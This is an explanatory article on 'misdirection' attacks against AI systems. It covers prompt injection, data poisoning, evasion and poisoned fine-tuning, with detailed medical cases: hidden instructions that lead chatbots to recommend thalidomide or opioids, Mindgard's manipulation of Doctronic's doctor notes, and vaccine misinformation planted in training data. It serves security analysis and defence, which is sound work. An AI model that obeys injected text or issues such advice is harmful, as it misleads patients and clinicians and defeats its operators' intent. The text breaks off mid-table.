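# Misdirection attacks on AI systems: how adversaries steer model outputs and decisions

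## What misdirection means and where it enters an AI system

In AI security, misdirection means deliberately steering a working AI system towards an output or decision that an adversary wants and the system's operator did not intend. A standard example is a driverless car that veers into oncoming traffic because someone painted false lane markings. Another is an email assistant that forwards private messages to a stranger because an incoming message instructed it to. Neither attack requires anyone to break into a computer, and the cameras, the software and the user's account all keep working normally.

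Three conditions distinguish misdirection from other problems with AI systems. Someone must interfere with the system deliberately. The system must still take inputs and return answers. And the output, or a decision based on it, must move towards what that person wants rather than merely get worse.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word "misdirection" in a public summary released in January 2024. It gives the lane markings as an example and acknowledges that no foolproof protection from misdirection exists yet. The technical literature has a more exact term, "integrity violation". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define it in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current edition of the NIST report behind that summary, as deliberate interference with an AI system to "force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce outputs that suit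 the adversary's objective. An integrity violation must therefore both defeat the operator's objective and serve the attacker's.

The report lists three other things an attacker may want. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information, for instance about the model's design, its training data or the documents it can open. Misuse enablement, which applies only to generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), means getting around the owner's limits on what the system will produce.

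Sorting attacks by goal can mean listing the same attack several times. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) raise this objection to NIST's scheme in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, noting that tampering with the model itself has three separate entry numbers. They sort by technique and arrive at eleven types, which is probably handier for an engineer with a checklist. For misdirection, though, the goal matters more than the technique, because one technique can serve very different ends. A sentence planted on a web page may cause a chatbot to give a false summary, leak a user's data or stall, and only the false summary is plainly misdirection.

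### Four points of entry

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre, the office where a company's staff watch for intrusions into its computers. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up reports on known threats, recommends a severity rating for each incident and can start a prepared response. An adversary can enter its decision pipeline, the chain from data to final act, at any stage: the examples from which its models learned, the alerts and files that arrive each day, the text it looks up, and the analyst or program that acts on its recommendation.

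Data poisoning means planting false or manipulated material in a model's training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. The attacker doesn't need to control how the examples are labelled. For instance, anyone can submit a suspicious file to a shared malware database, and antivirus software then supplies the label. Vassilev and colleagues describe an incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects such files, in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family and caused that family to be misclassified. They also describe attackers who sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted within a day. All three systems kept learning from new public input after release. Kiribuchi and colleagues include this feedback loop in their general model of an AI system, where data from daily operation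 returns to training, so an ordinary input can later become training data.

Some attacks need only a few dozen bad training samples, according to Oprea in NIST's summary. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a handful of chosen inputs, while a backdoor changes it for any input that carries a particular mark, which the attacker can later add at will. A buyer can also acquire a model or training software that a supplier has already tampered with.

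An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. In the operations centre, an attacker might alter a malicious file so that the detector passes it but it still does its damage. On the road, an attacker might paint markings on the lane or put marks on a stop sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and in the classic version the change is so slight that a person still recognises the original. Researchers had described the problem in spam filters by 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples against neural networks, and the field then grew quickly.

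Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Few real attackers have that, and researchers assume it mainly to measure the worst case. A black-box attack assumes little or no inside knowledge, so the attacker uses the system as any customer could and observes its outputs. A grey-box attack assumes partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its training data. Keeping a model's details secret gives limited protection, because an input that fools one model can also fool another that does a similar job. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) classes nearly all of the attacks it reviews as black-box.

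The newest opening for attackers is the text that a system reads while it works. This opening exists because a language model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's question and any web page fetched to help answer it as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction although its operator did not intend it as one. It is direct when the attacker types it in as a user, and indirect when it sits in a document, page or image that the system picks up later, in which case the attacker may never touch the system.

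Allahbakhsh and colleagues use this route in their operations centre example. The adversary plants an instruction in material that the assistant will retrieve. If the assistant obeys the instruction instead of treating it as evidence, it downgrades a serious incident and never passes the incident to an analyst. The case is a worked illustration, not an experiment, but it shows why the risk grows with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf and so doesn't need to steal a password.

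The pipeline ends with whoever relies on the model's answer. An attacker can exploit that reliance by choosing an output that nobody will question. For example, a missing alarm is harder to catch than an inflated one because it gives the analyst nothing to check. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can "weaponize the trust" that people place in generative systems, often through changes too subtle for the user to notice. Sometimes another program turns the model's output straight into a command, with no user involved.

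People can also catch the attack. Vassilev and colleagues cite a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages built to steal passwords, that sends inputs it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them with simple image edits, without the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The figure excludes any adversarial pages that the detector passed with confidence, because those were never sent to the analysts.

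### Cases at the edge of the definition

A service that an attacker has knocked offline fails the second condition because it no longer works, so it counts as an availability breakdown. Some kinds of poisoning also cause availability breakdowns. One early attack on spam filters caused so many false alarms that the filter became useless to everyone, without steering it toward any particular result. The distinction is less clear when only part of a system stops working. NIST classes planted text as an attack on availability if it stops a chatbot from using its search tool, and that is usually correct. But if the attacker aimed to keep a particular fact out of the answer, the same act is misdirection.

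Data theft, similarly, involves misdirection only in some cases. Someone who asks a model thousands of ordinary questions to reconstruct its design has stolen something, but the model gave only answers that the operator intended. When the email assistant forwards private messages, the theft depends on an act the operator never intended, so it is both a privacy compromise and misdirection.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their report, however much damage it does, because no adversary causes it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a failure an attack. A security tester must show a feasible route for the adversary, stated assumptions about what that adversary can do, observable behaviour, and a purpose of the system that the behaviour defeats. One odd answer from a chatbot meets perhaps one of these requirements. Because the same model may answer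 differently on the next attempt, Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept a success rate over repeated trials as evidence.

Jailbreaking, in which a user talks a chatbot into giving help that its owner has forbidden, is harder to classify. It literally meets all three conditions for misdirection: someone intends it, the chatbot keeps working, and the output moves towards what that person wants. NIST nevertheless classifies it as misuse enablement, and there is a good reason to keep it separate. The user who manipulates the answer is also the one who receives it, so nobody else acts on a false output. That reason no longer applies when someone else relies on the system. A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to approve a refund that the shop does not owe has misdirected it, although the technique may be the same.

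Ordinary camouflage, such as a net over a vehicle, hides things from both people and machines. It counts as misdirection if whoever hung the net expected a machine to be looking, which is now a fair assumption in war. But it is poor evidence of a weakness specific to AI. To show such a weakness, a study needs human observers who looked at the same scene and were not fooled.

The definition is hardest to apply to false web pages. Someone might write a page of invented health advice to mislead human readers, and a chatbot might later repeat it. The author intended to deceive but had no AI system in mind, so the first condition is not met and the chatbot has simply relied on a bad source. If the author writes the same page in the hope that chatbots will absorb it, the condition is met. NIST's summary of the earlier edition of the technical report classes this as an "abuse" attack, which inserts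 incorrect information into a source that an AI then takes in. Intent determines what to call the event and perhaps who is to blame. But the two pages may be identical, so an operator cannot tell the intent from the page, and a defence that depends on knowing it will not work.

### Fooling a model and changing a decision

Most research in this field reports an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, counts as successful. They argue that two such rates often cannot be compared, because the meaning of a rate depends on three choices: what counts as success, which population of goals the test attacks come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. When two studies choose differently, comparing their rates is like comparing three-year survival under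 one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Studies often differ in the number of tries they allow. An attack that works once in twenty attempts on average scores 5% if the study counts single attempts, but about 64% if it allows twenty independent attempts and counts any success.

Even a soundly measured success rate may describe only the model. Model-level success means that the model gave the wrong output, while system-level success means that the whole product or organisation then did the wrong thing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed full-size stop signs with attack patterns from earlier studies, filmed them by the roadside from 4 to 45 metres away, and recorded how often four object detectors missed them. They then fed those miss rates into a simulated car that also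 had object tracking, a planner and controls. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector, and the average over five pairings of attack and detector was about 45%. The simulated car drove towards the sign ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 miles per hour) and never ran it under any of the attacks.

The tracking software explains the result. Once the tracker has registered a sign, it keeps the sign in memory, so the car can still respond if the detector misses the sign in a few video frames. At 30 miles per hour, the car needs about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker had already registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

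The headline rate of 71.2% also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over nine distance bands, and in the far bands that detector missed even an unaltered sign every time. Averaged the same way, its miss rate with no attack is about 66%, so most of the misses counted as the attack's success were due to the detector's limited range.

These results apply only to the attacks and the system tested, and they don't prove that altered signs are harmless. Thirty runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 10%. The simulation also dropped detections at random in individual frames, whereas a real camera's misses probably come in clusters, which would be harder for the tracker to handle. And when Wang and colleagues designed an attack that took the whole car into account, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

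Researchers don't know enough about how fooling a model leads a system to act wrongly. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* notes a lack of research on why some attacks on driving models never cause the vehicle to fail. The same problem arises in malware detection. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), which studies a detector made of several components in sequence, argues that testing the components separately doesn't show how robust the whole system is, since any earlier stage may fail and pass its error on.

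Outside the laboratory, figures for attempted attacks can be easier to find than figures for decisions changed. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that several US states used to check people who claimed unemployment benefits, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Their example of a successful attack is a single criminal case from 2022, in which federal prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had disguised himself to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

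## Medical chatbots given hidden instructions

Many people now ask chatbots about symptoms and treatments, and some companies have built medical services around them. An attacker could corrupt such a system through its training data or with an altered scan, but the most direct route is to insert text into the conversation. Lee, Jun and colleagues, a team led from Asan Medical Center in Seoul, tested that route in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025). They simulated 216 conversations between a patient and a chatbot and added hidden instructions to half of them.

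### An attacker between the patient and the chatbot

The imagined attacker is an outsider who controls software between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension or plug-in. When the patient types a question, the malicious software adds its own text before the message is sent, and the model receives both as if the patient had written them. The patient would see only their own question and the model's answer.

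Every conversation in the main experiment followed the same six turns. The patient described a complaint, the chatbot assessed it, the patient asked for a treatment, the chatbot recommended one, the patient asked about safety, and the chatbot gave follow-up advice. The researchers' program inserted its text at the third turn, the request for treatment. They counted the attack as successful if the chatbot's recommendation at the fourth turn was unsafe or contraindicated (ruled out by a known medical reason).

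The inserted text took one of two forms. In seven of the twelve medical scenarios, it drew on what the patient had already said to make the bad advice seem to suit the case. These scenarios involved treatments with some real but weak or limited evidence behind them, which Lee and colleagues think is why the models' safety training didn't take effect. In the other five scenarios, where a model would normally object, the text presented invented research or guidelines. A language model can't verify from the wording alone that a properly formatted study exists. Each scenario received only one form of text, so the results don't show which form works better.

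Five board-certified clinicians graded the scenarios by consensus, considering the likely consequences, whether the damage could be undone, and whether regulators warn against the treatment. They rated three scenarios as moderate harm, all cases where red ginseng, a herbal product, might delay proper care. The four high-harm scenarios involved ginseng for cancer or bleeding, or an opioid for a cough. The five rated most harmful included opioids for minor pain, a dangerous drug interaction, and, for pregnant women, drugs that can severely damage a foetus.

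The team ran each scenario three times on each of three small, cheap commercial models, for a total of 108 conversations with inserted text, and then repeated all 108 without it. With the inserted text, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36, for a total of 102 of 108 (94.4%). Without the inserted text, the models gave such a recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations (3.7%). These controls are the most convincing part of the study because they rule out the explanation that the models give bad medical advice anyway.

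The 94.4% success rate is less reliable than it looks. It is an average over twelve scenarios that the researchers chose, and ginseng accounts for 45 of the 108 attacked conversations, all of them successful. Without those, the rate is 57 of 63, or about 90%. Repeating a scenario three times also provides less evidence than testing three different scenarios would. Three of Claude 3 Haiku's six refusals came from one scenario, in which it declined each time to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

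The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the gravest tier, but that figure appears to belong to the tier below. The gravest tier had 45 conversations (five scenarios, each run three times on three models), and only the three thalidomide refusals were failures, so the rate should be 93.3% (42 of 45). By either figure, the models were about as easy to steer towards the most dangerous advice as towards less dangerous advice.

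The bad advice persisted at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 conversations (69.4%). Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite repeated it in 31 of 36 and GPT-4o mini in 30, but Claude 3 Haiku in only 14. Asan Medical Center's press release, *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), puts persistence above 80% for all three models, which is wrong for Claude 3 Haiku. The controls matter more in the opioid scenarios, because by the sixth turn 10 of 36 ordinary conversations also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice, compared with 18 of 36 attacked ones.

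### Larger models

In October 2025 the team tested three flagship models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on the thalidomide scenario only. This time the program inserted hidden text before the patient's opening message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. In the remaining run, Claude began to follow the hidden text and then corrected itself. No model recommended the drug in any of the 15 control runs.

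These results show that a large, expensive model could fail badly on a question that standard textbooks answer. There were too few trials to rank the models or estimate the attack's success rate, since five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of about 55%. The results also don't show whether flagship models resist the attack better than small ones. The researchers refined the attack between the two sets of tests, so Claude 3 Haiku's three refusals and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's four failures aren't directly comparable.

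All three developers have since released newer models, and Lee and colleagues warn that updates may change how vulnerable a model is. Their percentages apply only to six models as they were in 2025, and a chatbot on sale today may be more or less vulnerable.

### What the simulation leaves out

The experiment assumes that the attacker already has access to the conversation. The attacker would need a malicious extension that the patient had installed or a breach at a company whose software handles the messages, and the study doesn't estimate how often either happens. Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection requires no privileged access. That may be true of text planted on a public web page, but the attack they tested needs code running in the patient's browser. An attacker with that much control has little need to fool the model, because the same code could change the answer on the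 screen. The study is therefore better evidence of how models treat text in the user's message than of how likely this attack is.

No patients took part either, so nobody knows how many would have followed the advice. The researchers point out that patients lack the training to spot an invented guideline, and a fluent answer that refers to their own symptoms is probably persuasive. But thalidomide and opioids need a prescription, which gives both a doctor and a pharmacist a chance to stop the error. Red ginseng is sold over the counter, so patients could most easily act on the advice to take it, which the clinicians graded as least harmful. In the scenarios involving cancer or bleeding, that advice could do serious damage by replacing or delaying treatment.

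The models also answered without a clinician's supervision or the checks a medical company might add. For these reasons, the 94.4% attack success rate describes the models alone. Lee and colleagues conclude from it that offering such models directly to patients is premature. That conclusion is reasonable for a model without safeguards, but whether it holds for a complete service depends on safeguards the study did not test.

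### Obeying an instruction and causing harm

The clinicians graded scenarios rather than answers, so a recommendation hedged with warnings counted as much as one that urged the patient to take the drug at once. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tried to measure this difference with the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark (*MPIB*), a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Of its 9,697 items, 1,226 are attacks. The rest are harmless or ambiguous medical questions, which show whether a defence makes a model refuse patients it should help.

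In 644 items, the adversarial text is in the user's own message, which the benchmark calls direct injection. In the other 582, it is in a document the system has supposedly looked up, such as a tampered guideline. A judge rates each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). An attack counts as successful if the answer is rated 2 or higher, while the "clinical harm event rate" counts only answers rated 3 or higher.

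There are two scores because a model can follow an injected instruction without endangering anyone. It might cite the planted document, or adopt its framing, and still recommend the right treatment. A hospital that looked only at the success rate might reject a fairly safe system, or buy a defence that prevents harmless compliance but not dangerous errors.

The following results are for five of the thirteen models tested, with no defence in place.

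| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: serious harm | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron 70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| MMed-Llama-3 8B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 92.2% | 64.1% |

Qwen and Llama have the same success rate against planted documents, but Llama's answers were seriously harmful more than twenty times as often. A buyer who compared only success rates would miss this difference. Extra medical training did not protect the last three models in the table. Meditron and MMed-Llama did worse than the two general models on every measure, although differences in age and size may explain part of the gap.

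Defences can also raise one score while lowering the other. One uses a small model to rewrite the user's message and remove suspicious instructions. With it, direct attacks on Qwen-2.5 32B succeeded slightly more often (83.6%, up from 79.1%), but serious harm fell from 68.7% to 53.7%.

The paper's results clearly show that direct injection caused more serious harm than planted documents in every model, although its introduction states the opposite. Lee, Jang and Choi built the direct attacks from medical examination questions, which usually describe a patient who needs a decision, and the indirect ones from questions about research papers, where a wrong answer is less likely to be fatal. The gap could therefore come from the route, the questions or both. Models may give more weight to the user's message than to a document, in which case the Asan team used the most effective route by adding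 text to the patient's message, but the benchmark can't establish this.

The benchmark has other limitations. Its "attack success" measure is a lower cut-off on the same severity scale, so it only roughly indicates whether a model obeyed. The percentages imply a test set of about 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks, which means that Qwen's 1.6% is a single answer. Every indirect test shows the model the planted document, which a real search might never find. The judge is a language model, Qwen-2.5 72B, from the same family as some of the best performers. When the researchers compared it with human experts, it caught 75% of the most serious errors in one set of 150 answers and 91% in another, so the true harm rates could be somewhat higher than reported.

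All thirteen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and most date from 2024 or earlier. MPIB therefore does not update the Asan team's findings on flagship commercial models, but it does provide a better way to score future tests of those models.

### Doctronic and the notes sent to doctors

Doctronic, a New York company, runs a medical chatbot used by patients and a telehealth clinic staffed by its own physicians. In January 2026 the state of Utah announced that Doctronic's AI would handle routine prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the agreement as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States.

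Within days, Mindgard, a London security firm, was testing Doctronic's public chatbot. In March, the firm's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reported that testers had given the chatbot invented official announcements, which it accepted. The chatbot repeated false claims about vaccines, treated a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin as standard, and gave instructions for making an illegal drug.

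The finding about doctors' notes matters most for misdirection. Before a patient's video visit with a Doctronic physician, the chatbot writes a structured clinical summary, which the service sends to the physician. Mindgard reported that the tripled dose appeared in this summary as part of the treatment plan. A doctor might well be suspicious of a patient who asks for a large dose of an opioid, but this patient had asked only for the standard amount, and in the summary the larger dose looked like the system's own recommendation.

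Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits from alarming results and from statements like one executive's remark to Axios that such systems were "some of the easiest things that I've broken". It did publish detailed evidence, and the company behind the chatbot did not deny that the chatbot had produced the text. But Mindgard's testers did not request prescriptions or take part in real consultations, and no physician is known to have read or acted on a manipulated note.

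Doctronic's main reply is that Mindgard tested the wrong system. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) also states that the tests concerned the public chatbot, not the version in Utah's pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, said that the Utah version takes medicines from the patient's records, can only renew what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It works from a fixed list of 190 medicines, and Doctronic excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes. On this account, a user could persuade the chatbot to promise anything without changing the code that issues renewals.

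If the description is accurate, it is a good answer to the charge that someone could talk the Utah system into supplying opioids. Mindgard's founder conceded that the firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. The description is a weaker answer to concerns about the notes, which belong to the public service. Pavelle said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide, but that physician is the one a false note would mislead. He also said the manipulation was confined to a single session. Mindgard agrees that other users were unaffected but reports that the stored note carried the false dose into the same user's later conversations.

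The two sides disagree less about how Doctronic handled the warning. Mindgard contacted the company on 23 January and sent its findings the same day, after a staff member asked for details. Two days later an automated message closed the request. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and a second automated message closed the request on 29 January. Pavelle told Axios that the company takes security research seriously and welcomes responsible disclosure.

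Utah's officials largely sided with the company. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed the report in a public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It found that the safeguards "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The finding about "typical users" does not cover the people Mindgard was imitating, although the hard stops do apply to them.

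On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued mainly that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician approves each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. MedCity News noted that those physicians work for Doctronic. The company therefore supplies both the AI and most of the evidence about how well it performs, though the state says it audits the key figures.

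### When the user is the manipulator

The patient in the Asan experiment is the victim of someone else's text, whereas the patient in the Doctronic case wrote the text and knows it is false. Tricking the chatbot into explaining how to make a drug is misuse, not misdirection, because nobody else relies on the answer. A user who plants a false dose in a note for a physician has misdirected the service, because the physician receives something that neither Doctronic nor the physician intended. Mindgard also describes a person who prepares a conversation and leaves it for a relative to continue, which would make the relative a victim much like the patient in the Asan experiment.

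Patients have always lied to doctors to get drugs. Doctors are used to it, and a careful physician checks an opioid dose. But the chatbot presents the patient's claim as a professional summary from the doctor's own employer. According to Mindgard, Doctronic tells the chatbot in its instructions that a physician is available 10 to 15 minutes after booking, which leaves little time to check the summary. Mindgard did not test how often real physicians would catch the error when given false notes.

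The same question will arise in Utah's pilot if physicians stop reviewing renewals before they reach the pharmacy. In the second phase, the AI may send a renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The pharmacist would have little reason to doubt an order under a licensed physician's name for a medicine the patient already takes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional at the company and the right to refer any AI-generated renewal to a physician.

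To reach the second phase, Doctronic must complete 250 renewals within a group of medicines, perform well against its agreed benchmarks and get the state's approval. One of the main measures is how often the AI and the reviewing physicians agree. This shows how the system handles ordinary requests, but patients trying to deceive it may be too rare to affect the figure. Lee, Jun and colleagues say that American and European regulators likewise examine medical AI under normal conditions and don't require adversarial testing. In Utah, third-party evaluators will now carry out a technical review of each new proposal as well as a clinical one, which goes some way towards addressing this concern.

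## False medical claims planted in training data

False claims in a model's training data can affect every user who asks about the subject, whereas the hidden instructions in the Asan experiment affected only the conversation where someone had inserted them. Planting false claims also requires no access to anyone's browser or messages.

### How a language model learns a claim

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. The text is split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more likely. If enough pages associate a vaccine with some illness, the model becomes more likely to do the same. This procedure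 doesn't test whether a sentence is true, and the finished model keeps no record of which pages it learned a claim from.

Developers can't read all this text. A collection of 100 billion tokens, small by current standards, fills roughly 150 million pages. Someone reading a page a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 800 years to finish it. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set, which discards pages for their length, repetition, language or poor writing but doesn't check facts.

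### One page in 100,000

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, measured how much false text it takes to make a model more harmful. They studied The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets that many developers have used. They judged seven of these datasets vulnerable to misinformation because people can add text to them without rigorous checks. Most of The Pile's medical content comes from PubMed, the US government's index and archive of medical research, which they classed as stable. A significant part of the rest comes from the open web.

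The researchers simulated the attack by having GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and mixing them into their own models' training text. They first trained seven 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 31 billion tokens each. One was trained on clean text, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for the other six. TechSpot reports that the six produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. It describes the percentages as shares of the relevant medical text, but they were shares of all the training text, so even the lower share came to about 157 million tokens.

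The figure of 0.001% comes from a larger model, with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers equate this dose with one million tokens of vaccine misinformation, or 2,000 articles filling about 1,500 pages. All the false text was about vaccines, so it made up a larger share of the training text on that subject. According to TechSpot, 60 medical topics together accounted for about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. If vaccines take up as much space as an average topic on that list, false articles would make up very roughly 1% of the training text about them.

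The researchers poisoned only small models that they had trained themselves, and none had the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Press accounts often misstate which models were poisoned. Even NYU Langone Health, whose neurosurgeon Eric Oermann led the team, wrongly writes that the misinformation went into popular models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The team used GPT-4 to help check the answers, and Llama 2 appears only in an estimate of what a larger attack would require.

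To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a medical subject, such as its risks or treatment, and let the model continue. Reviewers then read hundreds of these passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers didn't know which model had written each passage.

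At the 0.001% dose, harmful content rose by 4.8%. The figure is almost certainly in percentage points, since a few hundred passages are too few to detect a relative change that small. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives the p-value as 0.038, so a rise this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the poison had no effect. That is modest evidence, especially because the team tried several doses and this was the smallest to produce a significant result. The evidence that poisoning works at all is stronger than the evidence for this threshold. Carew also notes that the researchers tested only one training collection.

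### Why medical exams missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, which contain about 6,500 questions, many from professional licensing and entrance exams. The tests cover all of medicine, so a model could get every question about vaccines wrong and its score would barely drop. They are also multiple choice, whereas the reviewers had judged what the models wrote on their own. Models this small probably score only a little above chance on such exams, in which case their scores could not fall much.

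Tian and Rizoiu found a similar problem in a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. After they trained it on false statements about the spleen, its score on a general test of 14,042 questions fell by 8 percentage points. An identical model's score fell almost as far after the same amount of training on true statements, and the falsehoods accounted for only 0.2 points of the drop. Because nearly all of the drop came from the extra training, it was almost no help in telling whether the new material was true.

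### Checking answers against verified medical relations

Exams did not expose the poisoned models, so Alber and colleagues tried checking each answer. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements that link two medical terms, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. A program then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relations, which held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 links between them. The program counts a statement with no match as false. It also accounts for negation, so that it doesn't mistake "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" for its opposite.

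The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. NYU Langone Health reports only the first figure and quotes Oermann as saying that the method "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs".

The false alarms make that hard to accept. The screen's overall accuracy was 78.1%, and the three figures are consistent only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful and the screen also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A second set of results, labelled "manual", implies a false alarm rate of about 22%. Harmful answers would be much rarer in a working chatbot. If one answer in twenty were harmful, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct at the higher false alarm rate, and 18% at the lower one. A hospital could still use the screen to choose which answers to review, but blocking every flagged answer would discard a lot of good advice.

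A screen's value also depends on its database. When the researchers substituted another well-known medical database, the screen caught even more harmful passages (94.5%), but largely because it rejected nearly everything. That database matched only about 11% of true statements. Links such as "may treat" and "may cause" are also a poor way to catch a wrong dose, and the screen can't catch a missing warning because there is no statement to check.

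The team also tried three ordinary fixes: telling the model to follow the best medical evidence, supplying it with PubMed abstracts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The experiment can't establish that such methods are ineffective, although TechSpot concludes that they are. The team tested the first two fixes at the 0.001% dose, where the harm was barely detectable, so even a good fix might not have produced a measurable improvement. The researchers also acknowledge that models without chatbot training are bad at following instructions and using supplied documents.

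### Poisoned fine-tuning on patient records

Companies often adapt a general model to medical work by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those examples are malicious. They considered an attacker who alters a model and then distributes it, so a hospital could install it without knowing it had been altered.

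The team used 1,200 discharge notes from an American hospital's intensive care patients, 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The models' task was to determine whether each patient should have a Covid-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The malicious examples contained advice against the vaccine, prescriptions combining a common painkiller with a blood thinner (which can cause serious bleeding) and orders for needless scans. For comparison, the team also attacked the models with a hidden instruction and no extra training, much as in the Asan study.

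The original GPT-4 and Llama 2 results are out of date, since several generations of models have followed. The journal version, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), adds GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both released in 2024. The table gives the share of patients for whom each model made the recommendation.

| Model | Recommendation | Unaltered | Hidden instruction | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
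|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Vaccine | 100% | 4.0% | 99.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | Dangerous drug pair | 0.5% | 80.6% | 1.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Vaccine | 8.0% | 0.5% | 86.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Dangerous drug pair | 1.5% | 82.6% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug pair | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100% | 12.9% |
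| Llama 3.3 70B | Dangerous drug pair | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |

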